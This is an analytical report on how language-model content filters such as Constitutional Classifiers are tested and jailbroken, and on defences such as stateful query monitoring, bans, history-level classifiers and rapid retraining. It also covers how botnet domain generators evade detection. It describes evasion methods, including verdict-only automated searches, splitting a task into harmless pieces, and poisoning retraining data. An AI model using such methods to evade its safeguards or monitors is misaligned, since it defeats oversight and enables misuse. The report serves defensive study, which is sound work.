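Domain detectors learn from names that real malware has produced. To build Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues instead had language models write most of the training examples. They began with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones included school chemistry and common medicines.

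A model with no safety training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model wrote new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The researchers added harmless requests from contractors to reduce false positives.

The developer covers a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples. The data includes disguised requests from the start, so ordinary training also hardens the filter. Detection generally improved with larger filters, more training data and more ways of rewriting that data. Hardened domain detectors still missed most names from some generators left out of their training, so results on unfamiliar attacks are the most informative for content filters.

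A domain detector sees the whole name before it decides, but the output filter has the harder task of judging an answer while it is being written. One high score at any point ends the answer, so a long harmless answer gives the filter many chances to stop it by mistake. For the same reason, the researchers gradually shifted the training towards the highest score so far.

### Fixed sets of prompts

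Anthropic tested an improved version of the filters on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without filters to 4.4% with them. An answer counted as a success if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. All the prompts had already worked on a model with no safety training. The researchers also set aside 5,681 attempts that used only techniques missing from the filters' training data.

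An attacker drawing prompts at random from a set with a 4.4% success rate would get past the filters about once in 23 attempts, and would have a 36% chance of succeeding before being flagged ten times. But each success would yield only one answer, and no single way of rewriting prompts worked for all ten questions in the test. The 4.4% may also slightly understate the success rate, because Sharma and colleagues chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many prompts in their jailbreak collection as possible, within set limits on false positives.

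The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affected some users more than others.

An outside test suggests that scientists can be refused much more often than the average user. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes an earlier benchmark of biology requests, on which systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. The benchmark could not distinguish refusals by the filters from refusals by other safeguards, so some may have come from the models themselves.

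Fixed test sets are easy to rerun and useful for comparing versions of a filter, but they don't include attackers who respond to a block by trying something else. Cunningham and colleagues, who worked on the successor to these filters, warn that developers who rely on synthetic tests alone can end up with filters that fit a limited set of cases.

### Thousands of hours of human effort

Red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, can adapt to what they see. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of them to find a universal jailbreak for an early prototype, here meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The top reward was $15,000. About 183 people actively took part over two months. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's headline figure of over 3,000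 hours is cautious.

The participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also submit a jailbreak, learn which of its answers were detailed enough to count, and try again. Still, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine contained more than six answers that met that standard. Many of the best scores came from exploiting the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to include the expected terms.

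A sample of the participants' prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against one with ordinary safety training. An input filter reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output filter reduced it to 0.5%. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that strict ought to be hard to get past, so the result is weak evidence about filters that people could use in practice.

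In February 2025, Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week and set eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

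The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal use it could update them or investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

Chance could easily explain the difference between one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours and none in 4,720. If testers found one every 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The two tests also used different questions and rules. With only zero or one jailbreak found, the hours spent give only a rough estimate of how hard each filter was for those testers to beat.

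### A cheaper filter in two stages

Cunningham and colleagues retrained the 2025 design to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In further testing, red-teamers sent it 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. The researchers define these as attacks that draw answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Four of the attacks drew answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to develop.

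The 2025 design judged prompts and answers separately. An exchange filter, which reads them together, had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query. Red-teamers found only one attack that got the model to answer all the questions, and it took 100 hours. But the exchange filter needed 50% more computation than the earlier design, so the researchers divided the work into two stages.

In the final version, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), the first-stage probe multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The probe smooths the score over neighbouring word fragments so that one odd word does not trigger it.

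If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, itself a small language model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe has to be very sensitive because any exchange it passes is not checked again. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

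The table compares the four versions that the researchers tested. Compute cost is relative to the 2025 design.

| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Compute cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, retrained | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| First two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
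| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The drop in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic says the two-stage filters add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run one of its larger models, compared with 23.7% for the original filters. Some of the drop came from newer models and better engineering rather than the two-stage design.

The evidence that the final version is also harder to break is much weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in about 1,736 hours. Testers would have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time if the final version had been no better than the 2025 design, and about 48% of the time if it had been no better than the first two-stage version. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests.

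The refusal rate of 0.05% is half the 0.1% false-positive rate that working domain detectors often aim for. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original filters' 0.38%, but the retrained 2025 design already refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop came before the new architecture. The 87% figure also compares two different measures, since the 0.38% was an increase in refusals over an unfiltered model in a small sample, while the 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the new system flagged.

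Who takes part in red-teaming can matter more than how many hours they spend. In the bounty programme for the first two-stage version, nobody found a jailbreak that made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

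### Automated attackers

An automated attacker can make far more attempts than a person, and its designer can control exactly what information it receives. The closest parallel to the experiments on domain detectors is a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. In February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated search using only block verdicts found universal jailbreaks against two deployed filter systems. It took 660,000 queries for one system and 800,000 for the other, using accounts exempt from bans.

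Verdicts alone can therefore be enough to defeat a strong content filter if the attacker can collect hundreds of thousands of them. The number involved is more than twice the roughly 300,000 that Amoeba normally used against a simulated censor, and several hundred times what NetMasquerade needed against traffic detectors. It is also more than three times the 198,000 queries that human testers sent to the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++. A human test of that size cannot rule out success by a search that makes several times as many attempts.

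Developers' own automated attackers are usually allowed far fewer calls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a language model with no safety training that acts as a red-teamer. It tries to get the filtered model to complete offensive hacking tasks, is told about every block and can make up to 400 calls. A program then checks whether it succeeded. SC Media reported in June that this attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. In a revised version of the test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

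Anthropic said in June that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex ones. But 400 calls are less than a thousandth of what the UK AISI search used, so the test mainly measures how well the filter resists short attacks. Anthropic had also trained the Fable 5.1 filter on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers. If those red-teamers resembled the attacker in the test, this training may partly explain the low success rate.

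Gray Swan, an AI security company, supplied a more independent attacker, which it had trained on many kinds of red-teaming strategy. In one test, the attacker tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. It succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

OpenAI has published more about the scale of its automated search for jailbreaks than about how often the search succeeds. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, which it then reproduces, mitigates and tests again. It also reports that the hacking safeguards on the largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Neither figure is a detection rate, and a developer can block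 more activity simply by lowering the filter's threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter safeguards can inconvenience harmless users.

### Expert teams and the newest filters

Outside experts also tested the 2026 filters by hand. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, trying to reproduce known software attacks. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers assembled one by obtaining permitted material piece by piece and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. A filter that judges each exchange alone is unlikely to detect this, as Glukhov and colleagues had argued. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use.

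These tests were small. At the rate at which high-risk vulnerabilities were found in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, 6,500 queries would have about a 3% chance of revealing one. Experts probably find them faster than the average bounty participant, but a few thousand requests can still reveal only fairly obvious weaknesses. The public bounty programme for Fable 5 was larger, at about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that it produced no universal jailbreaks and two jailbreaks that worked only for specific tasks.

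UK AISI has had more success. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that safeguards had improved but that every system the institute tested was still vulnerable, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

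Such results may not apply to an attacker who sees only verdicts. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could examine parts of the system separately. This kind of access helps a developer find weaknesses quickly, but the hours testers spend with it are a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

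The time also depends on the subject, because developers concentrate their strongest filters on a few dangers, such as biological weapons. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for the biology requests its safeguards covered, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

Some of the newest robustness figures, from the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), do not measure filters because the tests examine the model without its production safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and attributes the gain to better training of the model itself.

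In the Astra card, the model succeeds against an adaptive attack with a budget of n attempts only if it resists all n. The same measure would be useful in reports on filters, because a success rate against adaptive attackers means little without the number of attempts.

### What counts as a successful attack

Developers and outside testers often disagree about whether an attack has worked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch, but Anthropic did not accept it as real. In another case, Anthropic concluded that a reported bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, but still trained an improved filter to block the bypass. Test results can go out of date quickly because the developer may have since replaced the filter that people tested.

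Anthropic has proposed a five-level severity scale, from informational to critical, for jailbreaks that enable hacking. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak's severity can fall over time. One that revealed an unknown software flaw in 2021 could have been severe then, but it would score nothing today if every security scanner already detected that flaw.

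Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is weaker than it may sound, because a technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability, even if it works on many tasks. The scale may be a sensible guide to how urgently a developer should respond, but the number of attempts per success is more useful for predicting what a patient attacker could achieve.

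False positives also affect the comparison. Anthropic gave Fable 5's hacking filter a wide safety margin, so it blocks many probably harmless requests to be surer of catching harmful ones. Fable 5.1's filter produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but it is still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

### Reinforcement learning from verdicts

None of these tests measured what reinforcement learning adds. That would require giving a learner only a filter's verdicts and comparing it with simpler attacks that make the same number of queries. UK AISI restricted its attacker to verdicts, but the attacker was not a reinforcement learner. Anthropic's 400-call attacker adapts to blocks within a task, but it is a prompted language model that was not trained on the verdicts. Gray Swan trained its attacker, but Anthropic gives no result for an untrained one on the same questions.

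OpenAI's GPT-Red is the clearest published case of a developer using reinforcement learning to train its own attacker. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which an attacking model improves through repeated contests with a defending one. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, which uses hostile instructions, placed for example in a web page the model reads, to override the ones it should follow. OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, which resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attacks delivered through outside content, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6. These figures measure resistance by the models themselves, not by a separate filter that returns only a verdict.

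We therefore don't know whether a reinforcement learner would need more or fewer verdicts than the UK AISI search. PKDGA and NetMasquerade suggest that one could work, but in the malware experiments, simply counting successes often worked better than deep reinforcement learning. Defenders have no good reason to treat 660,000 queries as the minimum for an attack, or to assume that reinforcement learning would be the way to reduce that number.

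## Tests of defences against repeated probing

An attacker who learns from verdicts usually has to collect many refusals, all of which the defender can see. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search got past two strong filters but drew a large number of flags. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, therefore recommends adding batch-level monitoring to filters that judge one exchange at a time. Defences that look for signs of repeated probing have worked very well in tests on image classifiers but only moderately well on language models. Withholding or falsifying verdicts looks less promising, because ordinary users need them too. Rapid retraining has produced the largest gains against language-model attacks, though mainly against variants of attacks the developer had already seen.

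### Linking similar queries

Someone who wants a classifier to mislabel a particular picture normally alters it slightly, looks at the verdict and alters it again. Each query looks harmless, but the series consists of near-copies, which ordinary users rarely submit. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a system meant to detect this series of queries rather than the final altered picture. A neural network converts each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar-looking images getting similar lists, and the system stores the lists from each account's recent queries. If a new query's list is too close, on average, to the 50 nearest stored lists, the system reports an attack and the provider closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

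The tests measured how many times the monitor caught each attack before it succeeded, which is also the number of accounts the attacker would lose. One attack used verdicts on random variations of an input to estimate which change would help, and another followed the boundary between two labels. In the disguised versions of these attacks, a neural network altered each query so that it looked different to the monitor but usually received the same verdict as the original.

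| Attack | Success | Average queries | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating changes | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Following the boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Estimating changes, disguised | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Following the boundary, disguised | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Training a substitute classifier | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The undisguised attacks lost an account about every 51 queries. The system cannot detect an attack sooner, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Disguising the queries raised this to about 140, but the attacker still lost 97 accounts to get a single image mislabelled. The substitute attack lost fewer accounts but rarely succeeded, even though it only had to produce the most likely wrong label, which is an easier goal. An attacker who somehow knew when detection was near could wait for the system to delete old queries. If the system kept queries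 for 100 hours, waiting to avoid all 97 detections would make the disguised attack take more than a year.

This system clears an account's history after each detection, so it flags only about 2% of the queries in an undisguised attack. The defence therefore depends on closing the account. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed instead in *Blacklight* that attackers always have another account. Blacklight compares each query with recent queries from all accounts and refuses suspicious ones without closing any accounts. It reduces an image to a fingerprint of 50 codes, each computed from a short run of pixels, and flags a query if more than 25 of its codes match those of an earlier query.

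The researchers tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected four of the attacks within seven queries on average and the fifth within 48, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers who carried on after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the system of Chen and colleagues. Attackers could also pause after each refusal until Blacklight deleted its records, but if it deleted them daily, the fastest attack would take about three years.

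Both defences depend on the attacker having to stay close to one picture. When Li and colleagues allowed changes four times as large as usual, Blacklight caught two of the five attacks only 40% of the time. A looser threshold raised the detection rate for one of them to 95% but did not help with the other, and it increased false positives to 0.74%. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) further studied attackers who adapt to such defences and reached the conclusion in its title.

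The difficulty is partly theoretical. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks stateful defences can detect at a given false-positive rate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) explains that defenders often choose strict similarity thresholds to avoid false alarms, which leaves adaptive attackers room to evade detection. It proposes combining a looser threshold with a second signal, how the classifier's scores change over a series of queries. The developer of a content filter also has such scores, even if users see only verdicts.

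Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left other kinds of input to later work. Fingerprints like Blacklight's were already used to find plagiarism and spam in text, but they detect copied passages, and a person can ask a language model for the same thing in entirely different words. A monitor that compared meanings would catch more attackers, but it would also flag more ordinary users, who often reword a question when the first answer disappoints them. Near-duplicate requests are therefore much weaker evidence of an attack on a chatbot than on an image classifier.

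Linking queries also does nothing against an attack that someone develops elsewhere and submits only once. For image classifiers, Chen and colleagues suggest combining their system with hardening against transferred attacks.

### Bans and the price of a refusal

Bans help only if accounts are hard to replace. Chen and colleagues assume that opening each account requires something that takes effort to obtain, such as a valid credit card or phone number. Replacing banned accounts could then make a long search much harder. If half of the institute's 660,000 queries against one filter had been flagged, and the provider had closed each account at its tenth flag, the search would have used up 33,000 accounts. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, so its test does not show whether it could have continued the search despite such losses.

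An attacker whose account is closed also learns that the monitor has detected something. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits of information on their similarity detector from each account if the provider closed accounts immediately. If the provider waited until the account's number of queries reached the next power of two, the attacker would learn at most 4.4 bits, but could keep using the account in the meantime and might need only half as many accounts. With a shorter delay that allowed at most 10% more queries, the best attack would need 88 accounts instead of 97.

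Li and colleagues preferred refusing individual queries to banning users, partly because a mistaken refusal does a legitimate user much less harm than a mistaken ban. Mistaken bans are a bigger problem when a developer has deliberately made a content filter broad. According to gmagazine's summary of Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 in June 2026, just under 5% of sessions triggered the model's filters. At that rate, an average user would have ten flagged sessions after about 200, and a lifetime limit of ten flags would eventually close the accounts of many regular customers. A weekly limit would spare most of them, but a patient attacker could stay below it.

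Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters block before any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The charge applies to the filters for biology, frontier language model development and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest in these areas, so the policy should charge relatively few people for requests blocked by mistake.

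The charge is probably too small to stop a determined group. Silicon Canals reported a launch price of $10 per million input tokens. At that price, 660,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $6,600, even if the filter blocked every one. That might deter casual attackers, but a well-funded group would find it harder to replace thousands of accounts than to pay the charge.

### Monitoring a user's whole history

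Batch-level monitoring can look for suspicious combinations of requests even when no two are alike. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested it on language models against an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and has a weaker, unguarded model combine the answers. This attacker tries to avoid all flags and is therefore probably harder to catch than one who learns by collecting refusals.

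GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of 50 forbidden multiple-choice biology questions when the researchers asked them directly, and about 51% when they split them into pieces. Filters that judged one prompt at a time had trouble detecting the pieces. Even after a small filter was hardened on examples of the same attacks, it reached an AUC of 76% at detecting these attacks, compared with 89% for jailbreak prompts.

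The researchers then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's history and passes them together to a classifier, which judges the user. A simpler monitor that kept only the most recent prompts failed once the attacker sent enough harmless ones to push out the suspicious ones. With the small hardened filter as the judge, using the history raised the AUC only from 76% to 79%. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 71% to 86%. The judge's ability to connect separate questions seems to matter more than its training on individual prompts.

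An AUC of 86% is useful for deciding whom to investigate but too low for automatic bans. Since attackers are rare, most flagged users would probably be innocent, and someone would have to review each case or pass it to a more accurate classifier. Attackers could also raise the false-positive rate significantly for every classifier tested by mixing in many harmless queries.

Simply counting flags might work better against an attacker who learns from verdicts. The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged about one exchange in 2,000 in real traffic, while a search with hundreds of thousands of queries probably draws thousands of flags. But a toxicologist may draw more flags for harmless questions in a week than most people do in years, so the count alone does not distinguish the toxicologist from an attacker. The monitor would also need to check whether the flagged prompts look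 like ordinary work or like a search for wordings that pass.

Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to one stable account. An attacker with many accounts leaves only a short history in each. Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing queries across accounts, which works only because the queries resemble one another. To connect dissimilar prompts from different accounts, a provider would need other evidence that the same person sent them.

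Collecting that evidence would make an existing privacy problem worse. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping queries longer than necessary puts users' privacy at risk. Their system does not need the original images, and Blacklight keeps only codes that are hard to reverse. A monitor that analyses a user's prompts together, however, has to keep readable text. It also selects the most suspicious prompts, which for an innocent person may be the most private ones, such as questions about drugs or an illness.

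### Withholding or falsifying verdicts

A defender can also make each verdict less useful to the attacker, instead of trying to detect the search. Tests on traffic detectors suggest that the defender would have to degrade the verdicts heavily. The Amoeba attack still usually succeeded when researchers withheld 90% of the verdicts, and the NetMasquerade attack tolerated some wrong ones. Neither test involved a language model. A chatbot also has less room to hide or delay a verdict, because the user is waiting for an answer and soon sees whether one arrives.

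Adding random errors to a filter's verdicts would harm ordinary users more than attackers. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, and its developer reverses 1% of all verdicts at random. The filter would then refuse about 1.05% of harmless requests, 21 times as many, and let through 1% of the harmful requests it would otherwise have caught. An attacker could partly average out the errors by making more attempts, while a legitimate user would just find the filter unpredictable.

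Li and colleagues considered giving false answers to attackers Blacklight had detected, perhaps to help identify them. They chose plain refusals instead because devising false answers would require much more computing and record-keeping, and the defender would have to avoid accidentally giving an attacker a correct one. With a language model, false answers would also endanger people the filter had flagged by mistake. For example, a laboratory worker who asked how to store a toxic chemical safely could be hurt by trusting the reply.

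Hiding the reason for a refusal is a milder measure, but it probably helps the defender little. If a filter covers four subjects, naming the one that caused the refusal gives an attacker at most two bits of information, and someone who has just asked about a dangerous virus already knows the subject. A legitimate user may not know it, because text they never typed can cause a block. Anthropic explains that its filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Publishing the filter's score would be far riskier than naming the subject, because an attacker could use the score to tell which of two refused prompts came closer to passing.

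### Answering from a weaker model

When Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 block a request, a less capable model often answers it instead. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported at the launch that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer most blocked requests in high-risk areas. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the safeguards covered certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic has since moved blocked biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5.

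Anthropic shows users a notice when the model changes and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Developers who use the API, however, have to set up any switch to another model in advance.

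The notice therefore still gives an attacker a clear verdict. The protection comes from the weaker model's own safeguards and from its answers, which should be less useful for a serious attack. A silent switch would be harder to learn from, because the attacker would have to work out which model had replied and could mistake a good answer from the weaker one for a sign that the request had passed the filter. Anthropic tried silent switching only briefly, for requests about developing frontier models. *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, objects to limiting help with such work even when Anthropic notifies users, because the developers affected might compete with the company.

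The filters also caught many ordinary questions. Silicon Canals reported that within a day of the launch, users found Fable 5 was passing routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. For a student, a slightly weaker answer about mitochondria is much better than a refusal. A weaker answer hurts a professional biologist more, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. The notice lets both of them decide whether to check the answer or use another tool.

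Verified access could help such specialists without giving anonymous attackers more feedback. Anthropic already lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for fewer cybersecurity restrictions on its Opus models. According to gmagazine, Anthropic also planned to give approved biology researchers access to Fable 5 without the biology safeguards. It would then have to protect the approved accounts especially well, since anyone who took one over would face no biology filter.

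### Retraining on new attacks

An attacker's failed attempts also give the defender examples to learn from. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) trained a small model to rewrite prompts before they reached the main model and, during an attack, kept updating it on prompts that the main model refused. They tested it against attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt based on the main model's answers.

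Four such attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 62% to 73% of the time without the defence and 23% to 33% with it. When the researchers switched off the defence's updates, the attacks succeeded 40% to 47% of the time, so learning during the attack accounted for 13 to 17 percentage points of the reduction. The defence did not worsen answers to harmless questions. The researchers warn that the updates take extra computing and that the defence may not work against entirely new kinds of jailbreak.

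Retraining the filter has brought larger gains. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a filter's developer one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the researchers retrained the filter on them. Averaged over three protected language models, this reduced the success rate of the same types of attack more than 240-fold. It reduced the success rate of variants the filter had not seen more than 15-fold. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

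When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar variants. Adding the imitations reduced this to about 1.3%. A developer who catches one attack can therefore block many related ones, so the attacker loses more each time an attack is discovered.

The 15-fold reduction does not show that the filter could stop a new type of attack. The unfamiliar variants in the test came from the same six types. In contrast, hardening domain detectors did nothing to stop Khaos, which worked quite differently from the attacks used to harden them. The test also did not let attackers learn from the retrained filter's verdicts, which is how PKDGA recovered after the detectors changed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may design attacks around it.

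Peng and colleagues point out that rapid retraining works best when each failure does little harm, because the developer can then fix the filter before the damage adds up. If one answer could help someone cause a catastrophe, a fix the next day would be too late. An attacker who learns from verdicts may give the developer an earlier warning, since the refusals begin before the first success. To use that warning, the developer has to recognise the attacker's probing among the other refusals, so rapid retraining depends partly on good monitoring.

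Human reviewers cannot label all of a large service's traffic every week, but a detector may be able to stay accurate without those labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector retrained weekly on its own labels was as accurate as one retrained on correct labels. The paper attributes this to how slowly universal jailbreaks changed. An automated search could produce new attacks much faster, and a detector retrained on its own labels might then learn to treat the attacks it had missed as harmless.

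Attackers can also try to influence what the filter learns. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked the method from *Rapid Response*, which they say Anthropic's safeguards use. By corrupting the training data, they made the retrained filter block harmless prompts or let jailbreaks through. Developers therefore need to check new training examples before using them, even though checking gives the original attack more time to work.

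## What botnet operators and misusers of language models do in practice

Nearly all the domain generators that analysts have found in real malware follow simple, fixed rules. Operators who wanted to be harder to block have often bought more domain names instead of improving the generator. People who misuse language models also tend to use simple methods, such as giving a false pretext or splitting a task into pieces. There seems to be no public report of a criminal group training a generator on a detector's verdicts, or running an automated search against a content filter. But skilful evasion is much less likely than clumsy evasion to appear in public records, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence than it looks that criminals don't use these methods.

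### Generators in captured malware

Much of the evidence on botnets comes from *DGArchive*, a database of generated domain names run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. In a talk on the database, Plohmann (2015) compared 40 DGAs. Simple arithmetic chose the characters in 34 of them, three combined words, two used hash functions (which turn the seed into a scrambled string), and one rearranged parts of a name. For 28 of the DGAs, generated names were the only working way to find the server, so their operators had good reason to care about blocking. Most of the 40 appeared in 2013 or later, after researchers had published detectors.

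Some of the domain-generation code looks careless. In seven families, one letter of the alphabet could never appear in the generated names, and Plohmann was not sure whether this was deliberate or a bug. An operator tuning names against a detector would probably have fixed it, because a letter missing from thousands of names is an obvious clue.

Plohmann also checked who had registered about 18.5 million of the names, leaving out Conficker's. The table divides these names into four groups, and the last row is the total minus the other three.

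| Status of the name | Names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had registered it | 18,350,348 | 99.38% |
| Registered in the takedowns of three botnets | 83,503 | 0.45% |
| Registered before the malware appeared | 9,646 | 0.05% |
| Registered by anyone else, including operators | 21,930 | 0.12% |

Operators therefore registered at most about one name in 840, and probably fewer, since the last row also includes names that researchers registered to study other botnets. Successful registrations would have given operators few verdicts to learn from. Over several years, the operators of all these families together registered fewer names than the 30,000 or so verdicts that the Amoeba traffic attack used in its most restricted test. Refused registrations would not appear in these data, but PKDGA's recorded rewards were above 0.9, so most attempts by a generator like it would have appeared in the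 public record.

Nie and colleagues' 2022 paper on PKDGA listed 31 earlier DGAs. The 27 that had appeared in real botnets were all zero-knowledge. The paper marked the other four, CharBot, Khaos, MaskDGA and DeepDGA, as unused in real botnets. No later report seems to describe a botnet using any of these four or PKDGA.

Ordinary DGAs are still in use. EfficientIP's *2026 DNS Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found their traffic in every month of 2025. The number of infected devices rose for much of the year and then held at a high level. EfficientIP sells DNS security and benefits when the threat looks serious, but the huge Vo1d botnet also used an ordinary DGA.

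Operators may not have needed anything better than a fixed recipe, because many home networks have no domain detector and a trained generator would work no better there. Trained generators can also use much more memory. When Nie and colleagues added existing full-knowledge DGAs to Mirai, malware that infects cheap internet-connected devices, it used 30 times as much memory as it did without a DGA. They designed PKDGA to use much less, so memory alone would not explain why nobody seems to have adopted it.

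### Buying every name

Some operators have changed how they use generated names rather than how the names look. *Registered DGAs*, a study by the DNS security company Infoblox, explains that the operator of a registered DGA registers every generated name, whereas the operator of an ordinary DGA registers only a few. Infected devices no longer have to try a long list of mostly unregistered names, so a defender who watches for bursts of failed lookups may see nothing. The algorithm can also stay on the operator's own computer, so analysts cannot extract it from captured malware.

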